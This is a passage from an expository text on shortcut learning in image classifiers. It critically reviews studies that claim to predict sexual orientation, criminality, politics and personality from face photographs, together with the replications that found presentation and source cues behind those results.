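Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on both NIH images and edited versions of them, then compared it with an existing network trained only on real NIH images. On the NIH test images, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for pneumonia and from 0.82 to 0.92 for hernia. In external tests, it improved for five of the six diseases, though often by less. The new network relied much less on unrelated diseases, but it had a weaker bias in the opposite direction. It tended to score a disease too low when the patient also had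 another, because each edited image contained only one added disease.

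## Sexual orientation predicted from dating photographs

A network that predicts beer drinking from a knee X-ray must be using an indirect link, but one that predicts sexual orientation from a photograph of a face is harder to interpret. It could be using the shape of the face, but it could also be using glasses, make-up, lighting or anything else that people choose when they take and post a picture. In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University started a long dispute about this by releasing a study of photographs from a dating website.

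### The original study

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating site. Everyone in the sample was white and self-identified as gay or straight. The researchers did not train a deep network for the task. They took VGG-Face, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, and put a simple classifier on top of it:

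1. They cropped each photograph to the face and ran it through VGG-Face, which turned it into 4,096 numbers.
2. They compressed these to 500 numbers that preserved most of the variation between photographs.
3. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted orientation from the 500 numbers, with separate models for men and women.
4. They divided the people into 20 parts and repeated the fitting 20 times, each time testing on the part they had left out.

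The classifier is a linear probe, so a good score means VGG-Face's representation encodes something linked to orientation. The table compares the classifier's AUC with that of human judges recruited online.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, five photographs per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The AUC is based on pairs of one gay and one straight person, so it does not measure how often the classifier would be right in a population where gay people are a small minority.

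These results support the claim that dating photographs carry information about sexual orientation. Wang and Kosinski also made the stronger claim that facial structure carries some of that information. They reported that gay men tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They called this consistent with prenatal hormone theory, the theory that exposure to male hormones before birth affects both later sexual orientation and face shape.

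Their main evidence for the stronger claim came from a second classifier, which received only the distances between facial landmarks. These landmarks are points that mark the outline of the face and the positions of the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. With five photographs per person, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

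They also measured how feminine each face was by training another network to tell men from women and using its estimated probability of "female", as *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes. By this measure, gay men's faces were more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces were more masculine than straight women's. But a network can also tell men from women by make-up and hairstyle, so the measure does not isolate the shape of the face.

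Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), from the website of a course on misleading quantitative claims, accepts the scores but questions two of the conclusions. Wang and Kosinski illustrated the differences with average faces made from the 100 faces the classifier rated most likely to be gay and the 100 it rated least likely. These averages exaggerate the difference between typical members of the two groups.

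The comparison with people was also uneven, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs while the judges had no practice at the task. A judge might notice a baseball cap and a beard without knowing how much weight to give either. The classifier's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything in the faces that people cannot see.

### Make-up, glasses and camera angle

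In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed that the classifier had learned how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about appearance and habits, plus questions about gender and orientation. Lesbians reported wearing eyeshadow much less often than straight women did. Gay men and women wore glasses more than straight men and women did, and were more likely to like how they looked in them. Straight men were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 they were 75% more likely.

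The researchers then tested how well such answers could identify the lesbian in a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman. For example, they guessed that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and guessed at random if both or neither did.

| Information about the two women | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Height | 51% |
| Eyeshadow | 63% |
| Seven yes/no answers, including eyeshadow | 70% |
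| One photograph each (Wang and Kosinski's classifier) | 71% |

The other six questions were about make-up in general, long hair, short hair, coloured lipstick, liking one's looks in glasses, and working outdoors.

For a rule based on one yes/no answer, the share of correct guesses is 50% plus half the difference between the groups in the share answering yes. The eyeshadow result therefore implies a difference of about 26 percentage points. Height was almost useless for telling the groups apart because the difference was much smaller. In the survey, 10% of lesbians and 5% of straight women were taller than 5 feet 9 inches.

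The survey makes it plausible that presentation alone could produce a score like the classifier's for women. It is weaker evidence about men, because the classifier did better for them (0.81) and the essay gives no matching figure. The answers also describe habits that a photograph may not show. A woman who sometimes wears eyeshadow may not be wearing it in her profile picture.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that camera angle can explain the differences in the jaw and nose, which make-up cannot easily explain. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and gay men hold it level, straight men will seem to have larger jaws even if the two groups have identical faces. The average faces fit this explanation, since the nostrils are more visible in the straight man's face than in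 the gay man's, and more visible in the gay woman's than in the straight woman's. But the researchers inferred the angles from the average faces and did not measure them in individual photographs.

The survey results also suggest simpler explanations for two differences that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones. Straight men's faces looked darker on average, which they suggested might be an effect of testosterone on the skin. But straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could also explain the difference. Wang and Kosinski also suggested that low exposure to male hormones before birth might give gay men less facial hair. But among men in their forties, those attracted to men had as much facial hair as those attracted to women, which suggests that fashion is the main reason for the difference among younger men.

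### The authors' replies

In their *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang answered that dating photographs were not especially revealing. Their classifier did about as well on a separate sample of Facebook pictures. This external test makes it unlikely that the classifier depended on something peculiar to one dating site. However, people also choose their own Facebook pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures posted by friends. If gay and straight men present themselves differently on both websites, a classifier that relies on presentation will also do well on the Facebook pictures.

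Kosinski and Wang also pointed out that human judges did no better with the dating photographs than judges in earlier studies did with standardised laboratory photographs. This suggests the dating photographs contained few extra cues that people can use, but they may still have contained cues that people overlook, such as a small difference in average brightness.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also argue that VGG-Face retains some information about lighting, expression and other things that change between photographs of the same person, although training to recognise people should teach it to ignore them. They report an experiment by Tom White, who trained classifiers on the network's output. One distinguished happy from neutral expressions with 92% accuracy, and another found every right-facing head in a set of 576 images. A cue such as glasses may also be the same in most pictures of a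 person, which would make the network less likely to learn to ignore it.

Kosinski and Wang published heat maps in which the classifier responded to the face and not the background. But a beard covers the jaw, and eyeshadow and glasses are also on the face, so the maps cannot show whether the classifier used these or the shape of the face itself.

The outline of the face predicted men's sexual orientation with an AUC above 0.7. This result is harder for critics to explain, because make-up and skin tone hardly affect the outline. But camera angle and facial expression can affect it, so it is not a pure measure of bone structure.

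The two sides are now closer on the cause of the differences than the dispute suggests. Calling Bullshit quotes an early version of the study as claiming "strong support" for the hormone theory, but the *Author Note* says that consistency with the theory does not prove it. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski said that facial images contain many non-biological factors, including self-presentation and head orientation. Kosinski and Wang also argue that the threat to privacy remains even if grooming explains all the differences, because many grooming choices are unconscious and hard to change. This argument is reasonable, and it requires only that the photographs carry information about sexual orientation.

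### A replication with blurred photographs

Independent replications are especially useful because anonymous critics have questioned the original data. They reported that the AUC fell below 0.57 when they reshuffled the data Wang and Kosinski had posted online and repeated the selection of photographs. Their report appeared in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, but Gelman had not checked the analysis. Wang and Kosinski had also added noise to the posted data to protect people's identities, although they expected this to make very little difference.

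For *A Replication Study*, his master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2018) collected 20,910 new photographs of people from many countries from three dating sites. He rebuilt both original classifiers and added a third that used no deep network. For this one, he shrank each face to 5 by 5 pixels and fitted a logistic regression directly to the colours. The table gives the AUC for one photograph per person.

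| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face features | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Distances between landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The first two rows confirm that dating photographs carry information about orientation, though the men's score was well below the original 0.81. The third row shows that a model can achieve most of this performance without any detail of the eyes, nose or jaw. The squares might still reveal a beard, dark hair or a bright wall. Leuner found that gay men and straight women tended to have brighter pictures, but could not tell whether this came from skin, make-up, cameras or editing.

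Success with blurred images shows that the pictures contain unexpected information, such as differences in brightness or colour. The Register (2019), reporting on the dissertation, quotes the caution that this success does not rule out that a classifier can also predict orientation from the face.

Some of that information may reflect which website each photograph came from. In the set Leuner downloaded, all of the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site, while about 90% of the gay men's and 93% of the gay women's came from sites for gay users only. Leuner notes that sites may compress pictures differently, leaving traces that a classifier can detect. Many COVID-19 datasets had a similar link between label and source.

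If the final dataset kept these proportions, a classifier that always recognised the site would have an AUC of about 0.95. Leuner's classifiers scored far lower, so they cannot have recognised the site reliably. They could still have used weak cues to the site, so the blurred-image result would be more convincing if all the photographs came from the same site.

### Leuner's tests of particular cues

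Leuner also tested several of the critics' explanations. In his sample, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair. He balanced the data so that half of each group had it, then retrained the classifier. In a separate test, he balanced the data for glasses in the same way. The AUC for men was 0.68 before balancing and between 0.66 and 0.68 in both tests.

Facial hair was therefore not the main source of the men's score. This is unsurprising, because a rule based on facial hair alone would have had an AUC of only 0.565 in the original sample. The test of glasses is even less informative, because 20% of both gay and straight men wore them, so balancing the groups had no difference to remove. Glasses were a more promising cue for women, since 20% of gay women wore them but 4% of straight women did. Leuner could not run the balanced test on women because too few straight women wore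 glasses.

Camera angle was not a much better explanation. Its correlation with orientation was 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the angles follow bell curves of equal width, these correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.52 and 0.56. The landmark classifier scored 0.62 and 0.72, so it must have used more than the vertical angle. But Leuner had already discarded photographs taken from steep angles, which would weaken the correlation, and he estimated the remaining angles with software. The classifier may also have used expression, because gay men smiled noticeably more than straight men in his average faces, and smiling moves the landmarks around the mouth.

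The landmark results also differed between the two studies, which fits poorly with the explanation based on face structure. Among parts of the face, the outline was one of the best predictors of orientation in Wang and Kosinski's sample but one of the worst in Leuner's, where the eyes were the best. A stable difference in bone structure should give more similar results in both samples, although Leuner's sample included more ethnic groups, which could have obscured such a difference.

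Finally, Leuner tested photographs that Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues had taken of themselves. Each person had posed once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay, changing the camera angle, glasses, and facial hair or make-up. All three classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label.

This test comes closest to changing the presentation without changing the face, and its result counts against the idea that glasses or a beard determine the label. But it used only six photographs, and the labels don't show changes in the classifier's score that fail to cross the threshold between "gay" and "straight". The labels from the classifier for blurred images also stayed the same, although those images did not show the shape of anyone's features. As Leuner notes, the two pictures of each person had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes, which could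 explain why their labels matched.

### Prediction from the edge of a photograph

For *Where Do We Come From?*, a 2022 dissertation at Northwestern University, Dawei Wang avoided the problem of separate websites by taking all the photographs from one American dating site. The final sample had 21,600 pictures of 10,340 women and 10,162 pictures of 5,124 men. Within each sex, Dawei Wang matched gay and straight people by age and number of photographs, then closely followed Wang and Kosinski's procedure.

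To test how well sexual orientation can be predicted without the face, Dawei Wang covered the centre of every picture with a rectangle and trained a new classifier on the covered pictures, then repeated this with larger and larger rectangles. The largest left only a thin border, 3.3% of the image. Another classifier used only 12 attributes that software had estimated from the photographs: six emotional expressions, three head angles, smiling, glasses and whether the eyes were open. The table gives the AUC, with predictions averaged over each person's pictures.

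| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Twelve attributes | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Photograph with the central half covered | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Thin border only | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The scores for the border are reliably but only slightly above 0.5, so the dissertation's description of the effects as large is hard to accept. The scores were higher with half of the picture covered, although some hair or clothing may have remained visible around the rectangle.

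Wang and Kosinski said they removed the background and showed the classifier only the face. When Dawei Wang cropped the photographs the same way, some background remained at the edges, so the original classifier could have used the background.

Gay men's pictures were also brighter than straight men's, and lesbians' pictures were darker than straight women's. Dawei Wang measured the face and the background separately and found that both differed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A difference in skin tone would affect mainly the face, so lighting, location or photo editing is a better explanation than testosterone.

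When Dawei Wang blurred each photograph into a single colour, leaving only three brightness values (red, green and blue), a classifier still did slightly better than chance. The journal version of the study, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), concludes that people cannot fully hide their orientation by masking or blurring their faces. This is true in principle, but a classifier this close to chance would reveal very little about any one person from a single picture.

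### Stereotypes in image generators

More recent models can generate pictures from ideas about how gay people look. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, tested one image model from Google and one from OpenAI on 1,002 artificial faces. They asked each model to create a gay-looking version and a straight-looking version of every face, in combination with four racial or ethnic identities, without adding people, flags or symbols. Google's model almost always complied. OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on the collection the faces came from.

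Datta and colleagues then trained ordinary image classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were 83% to 88% accurate, compared with 50% to 53% when both sets of pictures came from the same type of request. The result held when the researchers controlled for background, zoom and expression. Yet when they showed the two generative models a face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both consistently refused to answer.

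Artificial faces have no sexual orientation, so the classifiers could only have learned what the image models changed. The experiment shows that a classifier can separate pictures labelled "gay" and "straight" very well when the label reflects a stereotype. It does not show how many real people fit the stereotype, or whether Wang and Kosinski's classifier relied on one.

### A sufficient cue and the cue in use

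The replications found several cues that are sufficient, meaning that a classifier can use them to do better than chance. But Leuner and Dawei Wang found these cues by training new classifiers on altered pictures. A classifier trained only on the borders of photographs has to use them, while one trained on whole photographs may give the border almost no weight. Similarly, Bolaños and colleagues' dog detector did not use the ticking clock in its training recordings.

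A classifier may also use a cue that contributes little to its accuracy. Suppose the border and the rest of the picture provide independent evidence, both kinds of evidence follow bell curves, and the classifier combines them optimally. Removing the border from Dawei Wang's photographs of men would then lower the AUC only from 0.66 to about 0.65. Real cues overlap, which makes their contributions harder to separate. If gay men smile more and also post brighter pictures, a classifier might use either difference or both.

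To find out what a classifier uses, researchers need to keep its weights fixed and change one cue in the test photographs. For example, they could darken a thousand bright pictures or digitally remove the glasses, then measure how much the scores change. DeGrave and colleagues did this for COVID-19 classifiers by swapping the markers on X-rays. Leuner's comparison of six restyled photographs was a small version of the same test, but several cues changed at once.

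The replications therefore weaken the argument for face structure without refuting it. A high AUC on dating photographs is no longer evidence of a difference in bone structure, because lighting, backgrounds and expressions also predict orientation. But none of these results proves that Wang and Kosinski's classifier used only those cues. Covering the central half of the picture lowered the AUC for women from 0.70 to 0.62, so that area held useful information. It shows the shape of the face as well as make-up and expression.

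### The missing experiment

Dawei Wang concluded that dating photographs cannot settle the question and recommended standardised ones. Researchers would photograph gay and straight volunteers with the same camera, height, distance and lighting. The volunteers would keep a neutral expression, remove make-up, glasses and facial hair, and cover their hair and clothes.

Researchers could test the classifier trained on dating photographs, unchanged, on these standardised pictures. If its AUC fell to about 0.5, it had probably relied on presentation. If the AUC stayed near its original level, the classifier must have used something that remains when people cannot choose how they look. Researchers could also train a new classifier on some of the standardised pictures and test it on the others. Success would show that faces contain information about orientation, even if the original classifier had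 not used it.

The experiment is feasible, since Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people under controlled conditions to study political views for *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*. Researchers studying sexual orientation have mostly shown controlled photographs to human judges. *Emotion and Gender Typicality Cue Sexual Orientation Differently in Women and Men*, for instance, compares judgments of neutrally posed pictures with judgments of dating-profile pictures.

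Results from such photographs do not clearly support the hormone theory. Valentova and Havlíček (2013), in *Perceived Sexual Orientation Based on Vocal and Facial Stimuli*, showed standardised photographs of Czech men to straight women and gay men. Only the gay raters judged orientation accurately from the faces, which suggests that the standardised photographs still contained some information about it. But the raters judged the photographed gay men's faces to be more masculine than the straight men's, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

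Photographs also flatten the face, and Calling Bullshit argues that researchers would need to measure faces in three dimensions to establish a difference in structure. Even those measurements would not identify the cause. Genes could affect both the face and sexual orientation without acting through prenatal hormones, and diet or exercise could change the width of a face long after birth.

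## Criminality, politics and personality predicted from faces

Researchers have also trained classifiers to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal, how they vote and how conscientious they are. As with sexual orientation, the dispute is about which cues in the photographs the classifiers use. The evidence for a link with the face itself is weakest for crime. It is strongest for politics, because one study of politics used photographs taken under controlled conditions.

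### Police photographs and web photographs

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang described their study as the first to infer "criminality" automatically from still pictures of faces. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or visible scars. The 1,126 pictures of non-criminals came from the web. The other 730 came from the police, with 330 from public notices about wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face and upper neck, shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels, converted them to greyscale and evened out their brightness.

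Their convolutional network classified 89.5% of the men correctly, with an AUC of 0.954. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. They also found that, on average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip, slightly less distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the classifiers on the same photographs with random labels. Accuracy fell to about 48%, so the classifiers could not succeed without a real difference between the groups. But this check cannot detect a shortcut, because random labels also break the link between the label and the source of the photograph. Accuracy would also fall for a classifier that only recognised police photographs.

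### Smiles, collars and convictions

Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* offers smiling as a simpler explanation for two of the three measurements, since a smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart and straightens the upper lip. The web photographs probably came from professional pages, where people want to make a good impression, while the men in the police photographs had probably not chosen their pictures. Wu and Zhang published only three examples from each group, in which the non-criminals seem to smile faintly and the criminals to frown, but composite faces made from many photographs appear to differ in the same way.

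Other critics noticed that the non-criminals in the examples wore white collars and the criminals did not. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2017), Wu and Zhang replied that the classifiers were given only the face, which largely answers the objection about clothing. But they acknowledged that the collars pointed to another problem, because they had no information about the men's social class and expected accuracy to drop if they could control for it.

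Wu and Zhang's answer about smiling is less convincing. They said they had controlled for obvious expressions, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composite faces, only a more relaxed look. But a relaxed look is still an expression, and a classifier could use it without detecting anything about the structure of the face. Wu and Zhang also confirmed that the criminals' pictures were government-issued portraits, whereas organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. They said they had taken steps to stop the network from using differences in cameras or image compression.

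The conviction label is also doubtful. Calling Bullshit cites evidence that juries convict unattractive defendants more often, so a classifier trained on convicts might learn which faces juries are more likely to convict. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as ground truth was "a serious oversight".

### The "criminality from face" critique

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argue in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that inadequate experimental design is enough to explain results like these. Any difference between web and police photographs would match Wu and Zhang's labels perfectly, as image source did in many COVID-19 datasets.

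They found the same fault in a 2020 paper by Hashemi and Hall, who had reported 97% accuracy on 5,000 mugshots and 5,000 other pictures of faces. All the pictures were grey, the same size and taken from the front, so they looked well matched. But they differed in at least four other ways:

| | "Criminal" pictures | "Non-criminal" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One mugshot collection | Five other face datasets |
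| What the camera recorded | Printed photographs | Live people |
| Original file format | PNG, which loses no detail | JPG, which loses some |
| Original colour | Grey | Colour, later converted to grey |

Hashemi and Hall had noticed that the sources differed but thought this might have helped the classifier only slightly. While Bowyer and colleagues' paper was under review, one of the pair told Bowyer's group that Hashemi and Hall had agreed with the journal to retract their own paper.

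Bowyer and colleagues then took 1,721 mugshots from the US standards agency's collection and 1,721 pictures from another face dataset, and trained a simple classifier on the directions of the edges in each picture. It was 95.9% accurate on new pictures from the same two sources. When they tested it on 689 pictures from a third dataset, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it classified 63% of them as criminal. This shows that a classifier can come close to 97% accuracy without detecting anything about crime, although it does not prove what Hashemi and Hall's network used.

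They propose that journals reject any paper that takes the images for each label from a different source. For researchers who still want to test the idea, they suggest comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

They also argue that the task itself makes no sense. They imagine five photographs of one person, taken before the person thinks of committing a crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, after conviction and after release. A developer must decide which to label "criminal", but neither planning a crime nor being convicted of one changes a face in a distinctive way. What counts as a crime also varies by place. Marijuana use, for example, is illegal in some American states but not in others.

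This is a good argument against a detector that works for everyone, but a weaker one against a small statistical link, since something like poverty could affect both a person's appearance and their chance of conviction. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study that took all its photographs from one source, in which people guessed who had been convicted slightly better than chance. The published classifiers provide no good evidence of a link between crime and the face, but their failure does not rule one out.

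### What a positive result would mean

Wu and Zhang's reply also corrected a mistake in some press reports, which had taken accuracy of about 90% to mean that nine out of ten flagged men would break the law. The chance that a flagged man is an offender also depends on the base rate, meaning how common offenders are among the men tested. Wu and Zhang assumed that the classifier flags 89% of offenders and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are offenders. For 100,000 men, these figures give:

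| | Men | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 360 | 320 |
| Other men | 99,640 | 6,975 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,295 |

Only 320 of the 7,295 flagged men, or about 4.4%, are offenders, because innocent men far outnumber offenders. For half of the flagged men to be offenders, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 7% to about 0.3%.

This problem is separate from shortcut learning. Even if the classifier detected a real sign of criminality and ignored smiles and traces of the photograph's source, the chance that a flagged man is an offender would still be 4.4%. If it does rely on a shortcut, 4.4% is too high, because the 89% and 7% come from photographs whose source revealed the label. If everybody were photographed in the same way, such a classifier might flag offenders and other men equally often, and the chance would stay at 0.36%.

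### Politics from profile pictures

Studies of political views have avoided the worst of these faults, because photographs of liberals and conservatives can be taken from the same websites. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, taken from Facebook and a dating website. As in the earlier study of dating photographs, a face-recognition network computed a set of numbers for each face, and a logistic regression used them to predict whether the person was liberal or conservative.

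The AUC was 0.72 for American users of the dating site and between 0.70 and 0.73 in all four samples. People making similar judgments score about 0.55. Part of the classifier's score came from demographics, since white people, older people and men in the United States are more likely to be conservative, and a face reveals all three traits. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.71.

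Kosinski also tested how well a few recognisable cues could predict political orientation in the Facebook sample. The direction of the head gave an AUC of 0.58, emotional expression 0.57, and glasses and facial hair between 0.51 and 0.52. Together they reached only 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the network's numbers. The classifier must have used something else, though not necessarily the shape of the face. Kosinski noted that better measurements of expression, pose and similar features might explain the whole result. In an interview with Simmons (2021), Kosinski added that style, fashion and affluence probably differ between liberals and conservatives and show up in their pictures.

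Clothing can also remain visible after the usual cropping. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a network on about 3,300 photographs of candidates in Danish local elections. They cropped the pictures to the face and turned them grey, partly because red and blue stand for the left and right in Denmark. Heat maps showed that the network was using the men's shirt collars. After the researchers cropped the men's pictures again to show only the face, accuracy was 61% for both men and women, where guessing would give 50%. The network's predictions were still correlated with whether a candidate looked happy or neutral.

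### Politics from standardised photographs

In 2024, Kosinski and colleagues used photographs that lacked most of these cues. The 591 participants, recruited at a private American university, wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped their faces until no make-up came off. They held back their hair with hair ties and a headband, sat at a fixed distance from the camera and looked straight at it with relaxed faces. The researchers measured political views with five questions and predicted each person's score with a model trained on everybody else.

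| What the model used | Correlation with political views |
|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.23 |
| Face | 0.21 |
| Face, with the effects of age, gender and ethnicity removed from the political scores | 0.22 |
| Face together with age, gender and ethnicity | 0.31 |

Kosinski's AUC of 0.72 for profile pictures is equivalent to a correlation of 0.38. For faces without make-up or expressions, the correlation fell by nearly half, to 0.21. After the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, it was 0.22, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.63. Some of the fall may be due to the smaller training set, which had 591 people instead of about a million.

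A correlation of 0.22 is far too weak to reveal any one person's politics, but it is good evidence that grooming alone cannot explain the predictions, since the researchers had removed nearly all of it. Using software, they found no link between political views and any remaining facial expression, and skin and eye colour did not predict those views either. The model also worked, though less well, on official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, with a correlation of 0.13, so its predictions cannot rest entirely on a cue found only in the university's photographs.

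The results from human judges are less convincing. Kosinski and colleagues report that people did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but this was the highest of 15 results, each based on a different number of raters per photograph. It came from averaging 11 ratings for each of 145 photographs. A single rating was no better than chance, and averaging 13 gave a correlation of 0.02, although only 59 photographs had that many.

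The main objection, as with the dating photographs, concerns the angle of the head. Conservatives in the study tended to have larger lower faces than liberals, but *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* argues that this difference may come from liberals tilting their heads further forward. The researchers had asked participants to hold their chins at 90 degrees to their bodies, but nothing held their heads in place. The critics suggest using a bite bar, which fixes the jaw.

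Kosinski and colleagues accept that head tilt may have played some role, but they think it was a small one because head orientation had a correlation of only 0.10 with politics, even in pictures where people could pose as they liked. Three-dimensional scans would largely settle the question.

If the shape of the face does predict politics, the cause is still unclear. Kosinski and colleagues list three possibilities. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant, which may shape that person's views. Genes, hormones or family income may affect both the face and political views. Or people's attitudes may affect their diet, drinking and time in the sun, and so change their faces. The model would not be detecting political beliefs directly in any of these cases.

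### Personality from LinkedIn photographs

More recently, economists have applied this kind of prediction to careers. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) estimated the personalities of 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. They used the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The estimates predicted graduates' pay, promotions, job changes and the rank of their business school.

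These details are from an earlier draft, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025). The scores came from neural networks that Kachur and colleagues had trained on volunteers' photographs and questionnaire answers. Guenzel and colleagues used a regression to find the combination of the five scores that best predicted pay. They then compared the fifth of graduates whose scores predicted the highest pay with the fifth whose scores predicted the lowest. The table shows the difference in predicted pay in the first job after the MBA.

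| What the researchers controlled for | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Year of graduation | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race, age, attractiveness, features of the photograph and business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The controls for the photograph included blur, glasses, facial expression, apparent age and signs of digital editing. In a smaller sample from leading schools, controlling for grades and admission test scores made almost no difference. A link with pay remained after these controls, which are more thorough than those in most studies of faces. But the controls omit family wealth, and blur is only a rough measure of whether someone paid for a good photographer.

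The researchers also had only estimates of pay, which a data company had made from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The result is therefore about the kind of job people get, and could miss pay differences between two people with the same job and experience at the same firm.

### Does the score measure personality?

A score can predict pay without measuring the trait it is named after. Suppose a conscientiousness score based on photos correlates at 0.2 with real conscientiousness, which correlates at 0.2 with pay. If nothing else links the score to pay, their correlation will be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. A score that correlates at 0.2 with expensive haircuts will predict pay equally well if those haircuts also correlate at 0.2 with pay. Only a comparison with another measure of conscientiousness can distinguish the two scores.

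Kachur and colleagues compared the photo scores with people's own questionnaire answers. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, so the photo scores accounted for between 2% and 13% of the variation in the answers. Guenzel and colleagues point out that ratings by co-workers and other acquaintances do only somewhat better, at 0.30 to 0.41. The photo scores therefore contain some information about personality, but most of the differences between people's scores could come from something else.

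Other results give mixed evidence about whether the scores measure personality. Graduates with higher conscientiousness scores did better academically and those with higher extraversion scores did worse, as in earlier studies based on questionnaires and as expected if the scores partly measure these traits. But the correlation between conscientiousness and openness scores was 0.64 among men and −0.31 among women. Separate networks produced the scores for men and women, and if both measured the same two traits, it is hard to see why the traits would be related in opposite ways.

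Guenzel and colleagues also compared LinkedIn photographs of 273 people with pictures from their business schools' directories, taken about eight years earlier on average. The scores for the two pictures were fairly consistent, so they do not depend mainly on the lighting or mood of one picture. However, attractiveness, skin tone and expensive grooming can also persist for eight years, so the consistency could reflect these features rather than personality.

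The men's careers might even have influenced their photographs. Software estimated that they looked 34 on average in their LinkedIn pictures, but they had finished their MBAs at 30. Many had probably been working for some time when they posed, and a job in banking, for example, may affect how someone poses. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, an article from the business school where two of the researchers work, mentions self-presentation in photographs as one possible link between pictures and personality.

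Critics say this kind of research lacks construct validity, meaning evidence that a measure captures the concept it is named after. *The reanimation of pseudoscience* makes this objection to Kachur and colleagues' networks, which were trained on photographs that people had chosen and uploaded themselves. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compares the LinkedIn study to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Even a favourable post, Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), concedes that it is hard to say in simple terms what the five photo traits are.

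Another suspicion is that such scores mostly reflect good looks. *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect* (Yonemitsu and Imano, 2026) found that generative AI consistently rated attractive faces as more intelligent, trustworthy and sociable. This concern applies less to the LinkedIn study, because its networks learned from people's descriptions of themselves and the researchers controlled for attractiveness, although they relied on another algorithm's estimates of it.

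The 2026 version adds that people tend to work in occupations that value their estimated traits, and earn more when they do. This is consistent with the scores measuring personality, but employers also see applicants' faces. If they prefer sociable-looking people for sales jobs, the same pattern could appear whether or not those people are sociable.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving the questionnaire to a large group of graduates whose photographs and careers are already in the data. If the photo scores predict pay only because they measure personality, they should have little link to pay after accounting for the questionnaire results. Questionnaires are imperfect, so a small remaining link would prove nothing, but a large one would mean that the scores predict pay mainly through something other than the personality people report.

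## Large pretrained models tested with missing or edited inputs

Most of the networks described so far learned one task from a few collections of images. Developers now often start from a large pretrained model instead. In a vision-language model, for example, an image encoder turns a picture into a representation and passes it to a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Broad training could reduce reliance on shortcuts, because a cue that predicts the label at one hospital may predict nothing in the rest of the data. But the model also learns which answers usually go with which questions, and it may rely on those associations instead of the image.

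### Withholding the image

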